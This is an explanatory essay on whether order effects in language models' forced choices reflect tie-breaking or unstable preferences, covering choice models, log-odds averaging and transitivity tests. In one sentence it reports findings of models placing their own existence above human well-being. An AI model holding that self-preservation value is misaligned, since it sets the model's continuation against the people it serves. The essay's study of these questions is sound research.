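# Order effects in language-model choices: tie-breaking between near-equal options or unstable preferences

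## Order and label effects in forced choices

Large language models often have to choose between two things, such as two job applicants or two draft answers. Researchers who want to know what a model values usually give it a forced choice, a question that requires it to pick one of the listed options and doesn't allow "neither" or "equal". Sometimes changing only the order of the options changes which one the model chooses, or how often it chooses it. This is called an order effect. Some researchers think position only breaks ties between options that the model values about equally. Others think position overturns real preferences, or that the model has no stable preference to overturn.

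### One question in two orders

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a typical template. It presents two observations about the state of the world as Option A and Option B, followed by a question about which implied state the model would prefer and an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". The paper's outcomes include "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In a two-order test, a researcher records the model's choice with the parrot as Option A and the property right as Option B, then swaps the two descriptions and asks again in a fresh conversation.

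Suppose the model gives one fixed answer to each prompt. If it answers "A" and then "B", it has picked the parrot both times, and the order made no difference. If it answers "A" both times, it has picked the option listed first, which was the parrot in one prompt and the property right in the other. If it answers "B" both times, it has picked the option listed last.

Models usually answer with some randomness, though, so a researcher can run each prompt a hundred times and get a percentage for each order instead of a single letter. A model might pick the parrot 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. That model favours both the parrot and whichever option comes first, but combining the two percentages hides the order effect.

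Combining results from both orders can be badly misleading. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option in 62% of its answers, which looks like a mild preference for waiting. But it chose that option 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 96% and 92% of the time in those two orders, so its preference for waiting depended little on the order.

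An order effect is the difference between how often a model picks an option in one order and how often it picks the same option in the other. A single changed answer is only weak evidence of one. If a model picks an option exactly half the time in both orders, it has no order effect, but a researcher who samples one answer per order will still see the two answers disagree half the time by chance.

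### Position or label

Swapping the two descriptions changes both the position and the letter of each. A model that always answers "A" may therefore favour either the first position or the letter itself. Favouring the letter would be a label effect, a change in choice caused only by the name attached to an option. For example, in *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D on 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions, about twice as often as chance would give. D was always the last option, so results from this single ordering cannot show whether the system favoured the letter or the last position.

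To separate the two, a researcher has to change one and hold the other still. Two options allow four arrangements.

| What changes | The prompt lists | A pull to first place picks | A pull to "A" picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A: parrot, then B: property right | parrot | parrot |
| Labels only | B: parrot, then A: property right | parrot | property right |
| Order only | B: property right, then A: parrot | property right | parrot |
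| Both | A: property right, then B: parrot | property right | property right |

The usual two-order test uses only the top and bottom rows, where order and label effects produce the same answers. Distinguishing the two effects requires the middle rows. A model that simply prefers the parrot picks it in all four rows.

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether the options' letters or their positions bias models' choices more. Chujie Zheng and others attributed most of the bias to the letters. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated one of their tests and found that results varied too widely across models to rule out position. When it replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, the bias still changed unpredictably.

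In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resist order and label effects, then tested it by changing the labels alone, the order alone, and both together. On JudgeBench, a set of paired responses for the model to judge, it made the same choice 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another set of pairs, the figures were 62.8% and 66.9%, so changing the labels affected its choices slightly more than changing the order. When both changed together, as they had in training, consistency on PreferenceBench rose to 87.2%. A model can apparently learn to pass the usual test, in which order and labels change together, while remaining sensitive to each one separately.

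Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested for label effects by renaming options a and b as x and y. In the small open model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, this made almost no difference, while order determined nearly every choice at some deadlines. However, renaming still leaves the alphabetically earlier letter in first place, so it is weaker evidence than swapping the labels. Many preference studies, including *Utility Engineering*, change order and label together, so they measure only the combined effect.

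### How a model arrives at a letter

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Sebastian Raschka's guide to sampling sets it out: a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model samples its answer. When "A" and "B" are the only plausible answers, everything depends on d, the lead of A's logit over B's:

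P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At a temperature of 1, a logit lead of 0.01 gives "A" a probability of about 50.25%, and a lead of 5 gives it about 99.3%. Raising the temperature moves both probabilities towards 50% and lowering it moves them towards 100%, but no positive temperature changes which letter is more likely.

Zero is a special case, since the formula would have to divide by it. Software usually treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the largest logit. A lead of 0.01 and a lead of 5 then produce the same output, "A", every time. (Nearly every time: Google Cloud's documentation warns of a small amount of variation even at zero, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same behaviour in models that companies serve over the internet.)

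At temperature zero, the two-order test can show whether a model's preference between two options outweighs its bias toward a position or letter, but not how large either one is. If the model answers "A" to both prompts, the bias was stronger, though the preference may have been anything from absent to large. If it chooses the same option in both orders, the preference was stronger, but it may still have been tiny if the bias was even smaller. To measure the sizes, a researcher has to sample many answers at a higher temperature or read the probabilities directly.

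The account fits best when the model answers immediately. Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and the letter they choose then depends on that reasoning as well as on the question.

### Ties, near-ties and distortions

A model's "value" for an option is a number that summarises its choices and implies nothing about feelings. The value gap is the difference between the values of two options, apart from the effects of their position and label. Position bias is the tendency to choose whichever option is in a given position. Researchers try to express it in the same units as the value gap so that they can compare the two.

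*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives a worked example in which option a has a value of 5, option b has a value of 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, the model chooses whichever option comes first, a by 5.2 to 5.1 or b by 5.3 to 5, so it appears to have no preference. The example then adds random noise, drawn uniformly from −0.4 to 0.4, to the first option's value. With this noise, a wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when listed first. Averaged over both orders, the model chooses b 62.5% of the time, which reveals the small preference hidden at temperature zero.

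If both options had a value of 5, the model would be indifferent, and only position would decide its choice. The original pair, 5 and 5.1, is a case of near-indifference, where the gap is above zero but small compared with the position bias or the noise. Tie-breaking means choosing by position only in cases like these. A model that merely breaks ties will choose by position between 5 and 5.1 but still pick an option worth 8 over one worth 5 in either order. Preference distortion occurs when position leads the model to choose the option it values less. If the first position added 4 instead of 0.2, an option worth 5 would beat one worth 8 if it came first.

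Tie-breaking and distortion overlap when the options are close in value. If the options are worth 5 and 5.1, the model picks the lesser one whenever it comes first, which fits the definition of a distortion but is also a near-tie. Yin and colleagues count such cases as distortions and keep "tie-breaking" for a model with no clear preference. Someone who thinks order effects are mostly harmless would call the same case a tie. Part of the disagreement is therefore about words, and the substantive part is about how large a value gap position can overturn. Reversals at a gap of 0.1 leave the tie-breaking view more or less intact, but reversals at a gap of 3 on the same scale would refute it.

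There may also be no fixed numbers. The parrot might come out well ahead of the property right in one wording and well behind it in another, even though neither option's meaning has changed. Position would then be one of many incidental features that settle the choice, and it would make little sense to ask whether position had distorted the model's preference.

### What depends on the answer

Claims that a model has a coherent set of values depend on its choices being consistent. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the model prefers a to b and b to c, it also prefers a to c. When both hold, a researcher can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the model prefers whichever outcome has the higher number. Mazeika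 and colleagues gave 23 models forced choices among 500 outcomes and concluded that value systems have already emerged in AI systems and grow more coherent with scale. They also reported cases of models that place their own existence above human well-being. If the choices behind such findings were artefacts of layout, the findings would be much less worrying and would reveal much less about the model.

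Option order could produce intransitive choices even when a model's values play no part in them. Consider a model that always picks the first option listed. It is offered a parrot or a property right, then the property right or a sum of money, then the money or the parrot. It picks the parrot over the property right, the property right over the money, and the money over the parrot, which violates transitivity.

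Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by asking in both orders and pooling the answers, which would turn every one of that model's choices into a 50% split, or indifference. If order effects occur only where the options are nearly equal, 50% is about right, and the ranking holds with some ties. If they occur between clearly unequal options, the split either hides a real preference or implies one that never existed. The fitted utilities would then also predict behaviour poorly, because a prompt in ordinary use has only one order.

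The distinction between breaking ties and distorting preferences also matters wherever companies use models to compare options. When a model screens job applicants, using position to choose between two nearly equal candidates does the employer little harm, though the rejected applicant may object. But if position outweighs a real difference in quality, the employer passes over the stronger candidate.

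Order effects are common enough to need explaining, and their size varies widely between models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer in each of the four positions across a large set of exam-style questions, at temperature zero and with five solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy varied with the answer's position by 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and by 2.2 points for GPT-5.2.

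Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four recent models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. The study presented 496 pairs in both orders, with reasoning switched off. Swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. On Yazan's index of position bias, which runs from 0 (position makes no difference) to 1 (the model always picks the option in the same position), GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.07 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45. This suggests that GPT-5.6-Terra's flips went in both directions and largely cancelled out, while nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's went the same way. The flip rates don't measure how close in value the two qualities were, so they are consistent with both tie-breaking between near-equal options and unstable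 preferences.

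## How stochastic-choice models separate a preference from a position bias

Suppose a model picks the parrot 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The model clearly favours whichever option comes first. It may also favour the parrot, but the percentages alone don't show by how much. Psychologists and economists have long had models for people who answer the same question differently on different occasions. With an added term for position, those models can be used to calculate both a value gap and a position bias from the two percentages.

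### One scale for the gap and the bias

The conversion uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a model picks an option. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.731 has log-odds of 1, and 0.982 has log-odds of 4. Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so separate influences on a choice can be added together.

Call the options a and b. Let g be the value gap (the value of a minus the value of b), β the position bias and T the temperature. The additive model then has two lines:

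Log-odds of choosing a when a comes first = (g + β)/T

Log-odds of choosing a when a comes second = (g − β)/T

The sign of β changes in the second line because b now comes first. A negative β means that the language model favours whichever option comes second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this choice model to language models that judge pairs of answers, and traces it to Davidson and Beaver (1977). In the usual two-order test, β combines the effects of position and label.

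Temperature divides both terms, so changing it doesn't alter the size of the bias relative to the gap.

At temperature zero, only the sign of each line matters. The signs differ, and the answer changes with the order, exactly when the gap is smaller than the bias in absolute value.

Tie-breaking and preference distortion are two ends of one scale, set by the size of the position bias. A model with a bias of 0.2 flips only when the gap between the options is below 0.2, so it overturns only weak preferences. A model with a bias of 4 also flips at a gap of 3.9, where without the bias it would pick the better option about 98% of the time at a temperature of 1.

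### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

Suppose the model values the parrot above the property right by 1, its bias towards first place is 3, and the temperature is 1. When the parrot comes first, its log-odds are 1 + 3 = 4, and the model picks it with probability 0.982. When it comes second, the log-odds are 1 − 3 = −2, and the probability is 0.119.

Order averaging means asking the question in both orders and combining the answers into one choice probability. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.551. Averaging the two log-odds gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which converts to a probability of 0.731. The second method recovers the true gap because the bias enters the two log-odds with opposite signs and cancels. Half the difference between the two log-odds, (4 + 2)/2 = 3, recovers the bias.

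Averaging the probabilities across the two orders makes a real preference look like near-indifference. Without the bias, this model would pick the parrot 2.7 times as often as the property right. With it, the model would pick the parrot in about 11 of 20 answers, ten in each order, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. The bias pushes the probability of picking the parrot close to 1 in one order and close to 0 in the other, and a difference in value changes probabilities near those limits very little.

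With a gap of 4 and the same bias, the log-odds are 7 and 1. The model now favours the parrot in both orders, so a test at temperature zero would show no order effect. The averaged probability is still too low, at 0.865 instead of 0.982. The table shows the same calculation for several gaps, with a bias of 3 and a temperature of 1.

| Value gap | P(a) when first | P(a) when second | Average of the probabilities | Probability from averaged log-odds |
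|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.551 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.731 | 0.865 | 0.982 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.998 |

The order effect, measured as the difference between the second and third columns, falls from about 91 percentage points to about 5 as the gap grows, even though the bias never changes. So a smaller order effect when one option is clearly better doesn't show that the bias has weakened. A researcher would have to compare log-odds to find out.

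The averaged probability stays on the correct side of 0.5 in every row, so averaging preserves the direction of the preference, but it understates its strength. It also produces gaps between options that don't add up. Suppose a beats b by 2 and b beats c by 2, so a beats c by 4. Converted back to log-odds, the averaged probabilities give gaps of 0.54 and 0.54, which sum to 1.08, but the gap between a and c is 1.86. For this reason, Cai and colleagues warn that a single set of scores generally cannot fit probabilities averaged over both orders.

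In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a position bias shrinks the apparent gap between two options when choice probabilities are averaged over both orders. If a model picks the first of two equally good options with probability q, a small gap g moves the averaged probability by about q(1 − q)g, compared with g/4 for an unbiased model. The apparent gap is therefore about 4q(1 − q) of the true one. Liu and colleagues write this ratio as 1 − D², where D is the probability of picking the first of two equal options minus the probability of picking the second. If the model picks the first 90% of the time, the apparent gap is about 36% of the true one. With a bias of 3, as in the table, it is about 18%.

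They checked the formula on 18 language models judging other models' answers. They estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions, then used a separate set to measure how strongly the judge responded to differences in quality, with and without a term for position. Among the 15 judges that gave usable ratios, the loss matched 1 − D² almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale.

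For most of those judges, averaging over both orders only slightly reduced the measured sensitivity to quality. The median judge kept 93% of the sensitivity estimated with a position term, but gemma-3n-E4B kept 71% and Llama-4-Scout only 54%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs, and its fitted sensitivity to quality was zero even with a position term.

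*Utility Engineering* pools the answers from both orders, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) makes the judges' probabilities symmetric across orders before fitting scores to them. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports reversals separately because averaging would hide them, and it interprets each one as a comparison that the judge can't resolve. Under the additive model, that interpretation is too strong, since a judge with a gap of 1 between the options and a position bias of 3 reverses its answer but still has a preference.

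In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) considered the same shortcut for human choices, which is to treat every inconsistent pair of answers as a sign of indifference. They objected that in practice this would probably "make indifference all-pervasive".

Averaging log-odds is a problem when a model's answers are unanimous. If the model picks the parrot ten times out of ten, its estimated log-odds are infinite, and in the example with a gap of 1 this would happen 83% of the time when the parrot comes first. Davidson and Marschak found the same problem with people, who always take 6 cents over 5 cents and 50,000 cents over nothing. Choice frequencies alone would make those two gaps in value equal. Reading the probabilities directly from the model helps. If a company doesn't expose them, researchers can fit the values and the bias jointly to answers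 about many pairs, so that a single unanimous result doesn't determine the estimate.

Cai and colleagues prove that a suitable loop of comparisons is enough for a joint fit, even if not every pair appears in both orders. In the previous section, the three questions put to a model that always picks the first option form such a loop, because each option is listed first once and second once. If we add the log-odds of choosing the first-listed option across all three questions, the value gaps cancel and leave 3β. The cycle that looked like a failure of transitivity therefore measures the bias, provided that the bias is the same in all three questions.

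### Noise around one ranking, or several rankings

The additive model predicts probabilities, so it needs a source of randomness. In a random utility model, each option's value varies randomly, and the chooser takes the option with the highest value at that moment. Different assumptions about how the values vary give different formulas for the choice probabilities.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered observers who compared things like weights or samples of handwriting and could not answer "equal". The same sample seems better on some occasions than on others. Thurstone defined the scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution, and he let their spread differ from sample to sample. If the fluctuations are independent, the formula is

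P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where μ is an option's average value, σ is the standard deviation of its noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. To include position, we add β to the average value of whichever option comes first.

Mazeika and colleagues fit this model to language models, with a separate average and spread for each outcome. Their formula has no position term, so any position bias in the pooled answers would show up as smaller gaps between averages or wider spreads.

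The logit model starts from a simpler rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce set out in 1959. Each option has a positive weight, and the chooser picks it with probability proportional to that weight. If the weight is e^(value/T), the rule gives the log-odds in the additive model. The economist Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) connected this formula to random utility. The noise that produces it follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. For two options, the normal and Gumbel versions give nearly the same probabilities when their scales match. They differ mainly when the gap in value is large, where the logit model gives the worse option a somewhat better chance.

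Both models, as researchers usually apply them, assume one underlying ranking that noise obscures. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, Block and Marschak (1959) instead studied a chooser that has several complete rankings and draws one each time. A model that picks the parrot 55% of the time might be nearly indifferent, or it might be far from indifferent, drawing a ranking with the parrot near the top in 55% of its answers and one with the parrot near the bottom in the other 45%.

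In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that language models work more like the second chooser, because they learn from millions of authors whose values conflict. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) test models against both possibilities. Having several rankings seems especially natural for a model that reasons in writing before answering, since it may settle on a different consideration in each run.

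The two accounts overlap mathematically. A model that draws a whole ranking at random is also a random utility model, because each ranking can be represented by assigning numbers to its options. But the noise in that model moves the values of several options together, while the simple Thurstone and logit models give each option independent noise. No experiment on a single pair of options can distinguish the two accounts.

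### Why softmax sampling is not evidence of a preference

Softmax is the standard formula for turning a language model's logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that sampling from it is equivalent to McFadden's logit model, which is a random utility model.

1. Give each token i a score equal to its logit u_i plus T times a random number ε_i. Draw these numbers independently from a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a number below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The token with the highest score wins.
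2. Hold ε_i fixed for the moment. Token i beats token j if ε_j is below (u_i − u_j)/T + ε_i. The draws are independent, so the probability that token i beats every rival is the product of the separate probabilities.
3. Average that product over all possible values of ε_i. Substituting t = e^(−ε_i) reduces the calculation to the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Here K is the sum of e^((u_j − u_i)/T) over all tokens j, including i itself.
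4. Rearrange 1/K into e^(u_i/T) divided by the sum of e^(u_j/T) over all tokens. This is the softmax formula.

If "A" and "B" are the only plausible tokens, K is 1 + e^(−d/T), where d is A's logit minus B's. The previous section's formula for P(A) is 1/K.

The proof assumes only that the logits are numbers, so it applies equally well when a model completes "The capital of France is" or reports the result of an imaginary coin toss. It also applies to a model that puts the logit of "A" 3 above the logit of "B" in every forced choice, whatever the options are. In the theorem's terms, that model gives "A" a higher utility than "B", even though it places no value on what the options describe.

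The utility in the theorem belongs to a token in one particular prompt. It reflects a preference for the parrot only if some of it stays with the parrot when the parrot appears in a different position or alongside a different alternative. Buchanan and Foster accept this and treat the usual requirements for a preference as claims to test. They point out that the ranking within a single prompt is automatically transitive, since any set of numbers has an order, so only comparisons across prompts can be informative. McFadden (1976) had made a similar point about the logit model in general in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, noting that researchers can use or misuse the model without any theory of choice behind it.

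The additive model assumes more than softmax does, but it can't be tested with one pair of options either. Two orders give two probabilities, and the model has two unknowns, g and β, so it fits any result short of 0% or 100%. Three options are enough for a test, because three pairs in two orders give six probabilities, which the model must fit with two independent gaps and one bias. The gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, and the bias must be the same for all three pairs.

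### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity concerns fixed choices, so researchers need a version that uses probabilities for a chooser whose answers vary. P(a,b) is the probability of choosing a over b. Davidson and Marschak define two versions, both of which start from the condition that P(a,b) and P(b,c) are at least 1/2.

When P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least 1/2, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the two. For example, if P(a,b) is 0.6 and P(b,c) is 0.8, the weak version allows any P(a,c) from 0.5 upwards, while the strong version requires at least 0.8.

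The notation P(a,b) doesn't record the order in which the options appear, so a model that picks a 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other doesn't have a single P(a,b). Before applying either definition, a researcher has to fix the order, average over both orders, or estimate the bias and remove it.

| Model of choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with independent noise of the same kind on every option | Always holds | Always holds |
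| One ranking, with independent normal noise of unequal spread | Always holds | Can fail |
| A draw from several rankings | Can fail | Can fail |

The first row covers the logit model and Thurstone's model with equal spreads. In both, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the value gap and rises with it. If a is worth at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, the gap between a and c is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps, so the probability of choosing a over c is at least as high as that of choosing a over b or b over c. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) formally proves the weak version for noise of this kind.

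Unequal noise breaks the strong version. Suppose a, b and c have average values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and their noise has standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Thurstone's formula gives:

- P(a,b) = Φ(0.5/3.002) ≈ 0.57
- P(b,c) = Φ(0.5/0.141) ≈ 0.9998
- P(a,c) = Φ(1/3.002) ≈ 0.63

The strong version would require P(a,c) to be at least 0.9998. The chooser still has a single ranking with a at the top, but option a is hard to assess, so it often loses even to options worth much less on average.

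Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes a similar case with handwriting. Samples B and C are equally good on average, and judges split evenly between them, but they disagree widely about C. They choose B over the poorer sample A about 90 or 95% of the time, but choose C over A only 70 or 80% of the time. The strong version would require C to beat A at least as often as B does.

Thurstone's model with unequal spreads does satisfy an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity. In the form that *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses, P(a,c) must exceed the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c), unless all three are equal. The example passes, since 0.63 is above 0.57. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a general class of models that satisfy this condition. In these models, the chooser's accuracy depends on the value gap between the two options divided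 by a measure of how hard they are to compare.

When researchers use the strong version as a test for a single ranking, a failure doesn't rule out one ranking with more noise on some options than on others. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the strong version, which is true under their definition of those models as having identical, independent noise. The version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fit falls outside that definition because it lets the spread of the noise differ between options.

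A mixture of rankings can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose a chooser draws one of three rankings with equal probability: a > b > c, b > c > a, or c > a > b. It picks a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each. The overall choices form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive.

No single ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, so each draw from a mixture of rankings satisfies at most two of the three, and the three probabilities add up to at most 2. The model that always picks the first option produces a total of 3 in the looped layout, where a is listed before b, b before c and c before a. No mixture of rankings can explain that total unless the order of the options changes which ranking the model draws.

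Averaging over the two orders removes this cycle. If the bias is the same for every pair, then however large it is, the averaged probability still rises with the value gap and equals 0.5 when the gap is zero. The averaged choices therefore satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, so transitive averages are not evidence that position has little influence.

### When the bias depends on the options

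The additive model uses the same position bias, β, for every pair, so it cannot represent a bias whose size or direction depends on the options.

A position bias could easily change direction depending on whether the options are good or bad. Suppose a model gives 20% more weight to the value of the first option and chooses at a temperature of 1. If a is worth 10 and b is worth 9, the log-odds of choosing a are 12 − 9 = 3 when a comes first and 10 − 10.8 = −0.8 when it comes second. Half their sum is 1.1, close to the true gap of 1, and half their difference gives a bias of 1.9 towards first place. If a is instead worth −9 and b is worth −10, the true gap is still 1, but the log-odds become −0.8 and 3. The estimated gap is again 1.1, but the bias is now 1.9 towards second place, because the extra weight makes the first option's value more negative.

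A study with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pairs would find an average bias of zero in this model, even though position strongly affects its choice in every pair. Real estimates can also depend on which pairs are used. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment with investment portfolios, Qwen3-8B had an average bias of about 0.3 towards the first option on one set of pairs and about 1 towards the second option on another. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B changed little.

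A researcher can instead give every pair its own position bias, β. The researcher can still estimate the gaps and check whether they add up across pairs, but the bias no longer predicts anything because it is fitted separately to each pair.

The problem is harder if first place benefits some options more than others. Suppose first place adds 4 to the value of the parrot and nothing to the value of the property right, and the two are equally attractive when the parrot comes second. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the parrot with probability 0.982 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives a gap of 2 in the parrot's favour. But the gap is 0 if the parrot's real value is its value in second place, and 4 if it is its value in first place. The estimate of 2 is the midpoint, and the model's choices give no reason to prefer it to the other two.

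## The case that models use position to express indifference

Mazeika and colleagues make the fullest case that position only breaks ties. Even the strongest models they tested sometimes give the same letter in both orders, but they interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when the prompt forces it to choose. If they are right, researchers can count such pairs as 50–50 splits and still measure what the model values.

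### Evidence that the models have values at all

A model can use position to break ties only if it has a ranking in which some options tie, so the case starts from the main results of *Utility Engineering*. The paper's 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues put most prompts to each model ten times at a temperature of 1, then pooled the answers from the two orders. Testing all 124,750 possible pairs would have been expensive, so they began with a random selection, fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, and kept adding pairs whose fitted values were close together. If the tie-breaking view is right, order effects should occur in exactly those pairs, so they should be more common in this data than in a random sample.

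The models all date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more confident preferences. Confidence is calculated from answers pooled across both orders, so it is high only if a model picks the same option in each. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that order effects become rare in larger models. Results from newer models don't clearly support this. In the 2026 test of personal qualities described earlier, order changed nearly half of Claude Sonnet 5's decisive choices, though many of those qualities may be close in value.

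Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. In the largest, choices among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. A model that always answered "A" would have a pooled probability of 50% for every pair, and choices drawn from those probabilities would form a cycle 25% of the time. Position therefore can't have decided most of the largest models' choices.

Two other results come from settings with no first or second option. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the value of each outcome from a model's internal activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted values did. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

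Chawla and colleagues dispute the claim that a single ranking lies behind such choices. They tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each, and found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity even when the prompt wording and option order stayed the same. Unequal noise around a single ranking could explain those violations, but one of the study's examples is a cycle. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

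### The argument of Appendix G

After a critic on X posted examples in which order mattered more than content, Mazeika and colleagues added Appendix G on order effects. They had already noticed a pattern in low-confidence pairs, where the model doesn't reliably pick the same outcome in both orders. They drew five such pairs at random for GPT-4o and five for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o often favoured "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Each model leaned the same way across its pairs, as expected if it used position to break ties.

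They then compared utility models fitted with and without pooling the two orders. The pooled fits predicted held-out choices much better for a wide range of language models. They take this as strong evidence for their view, because pooling turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which is the correct label for an indifferent model.

Their last piece of evidence is an example in which GPT-4o chooses between a sum of money and a car.

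| Sum offered against the car | Answer with the money as A | Answer with the car as A | What GPT-4o picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | B | A | the car, both times |
| 3,000 dollars | A | A | whichever comes first |
| 10,000 dollars | A | B | the money, both times |

GPT-4o responds to the content of the options, since it takes the car over a small sum and a large sum over the car. It chooses by letter rather than content only at the amount in between, where a buyer would expect a tie. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that order effects are "a learned mechanism for indicating neutrality".

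### Measuring closeness without using order

The evidence from low-confidence pairs is partly circular. A pair counts as low-confidence when the model fails to pick the same outcome in both orders. This could also happen if the model strongly preferred one outcome but had an even stronger position bias. The ten pairs show which letter each model leans towards, but not that the outcomes were close in value. Showing that would require a measure of closeness that the order can't affect.

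In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B sort bank customers' questions and newsgroup posts into 20 categories. They showed the model the whole list, but also asked it about each category separately and turned its yes-or-no probabilities into a score. They then shuffled the list and counted how often the answer changed.

| Probability of the top category when scored alone | Answers that changed after a shuffle |
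|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | more than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | about 17% |
| 0.999 and above | 7% |

This is better evidence for the tie-breaking view than anything in Appendix G, because the order of the list doesn't affect the separate scores. Also, in over 90% of the cases where the model's answer changed, its answer before or after the shuffle was one of its three highest-scoring categories.

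The 7% of answers that changed even when the separate scores were almost certain are harder to explain as tie-breaking, though the separate scores may have been wrong in some of those cases. These tasks also have correct answers, so the scores measure the model's uncertainty about a fact, which may not behave like a small difference in value. Huang and colleagues also found that when the model saw the full list, it gave its top answer an average probability between 93% and 99.5% in every group, so a high probability in one order doesn't mean that the model would give the same answer in another.

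### Choosing from a list

Economists have a theory of choosers who break ties by position and are otherwise consistent. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) study someone who sees the options one at a time, such as a shopper scrolling down a page. Their main condition, partition independence, is that choosing from the whole list must give the same result as splitting the list in two, picking a winner from each part and then choosing between the winners.

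Rubinstein and Salant prove that a chooser satisfies this condition exactly when it has a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed, and always takes either the first or the last of the top-ranked options. Whether it takes the first or the last is fixed for each group of tied options. They give the example of an employer who grades all the candidates and, if several share the top grade, hires whichever of them applied first.

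The proof ranks options by what is effectively the two-order test. If the chooser picks a over b in both orders, a ranks higher. If the chooser picks the first option in both orders, or the last in both, a and b are tied. Mazeika and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's answers the same way.

Satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, is a special case of Rubinstein and Salant's theory. A satisficer takes the first option that meets some standard, or the last option on the list if none does. Rubinstein and Salant put all the acceptable options in one tied group with the rule "first", and all the unacceptable ones in a lower tied group with the rule "last". The chooser takes an option from the lower group only when the list has no acceptable ones, so these rules give the satisficer's choice for every list.

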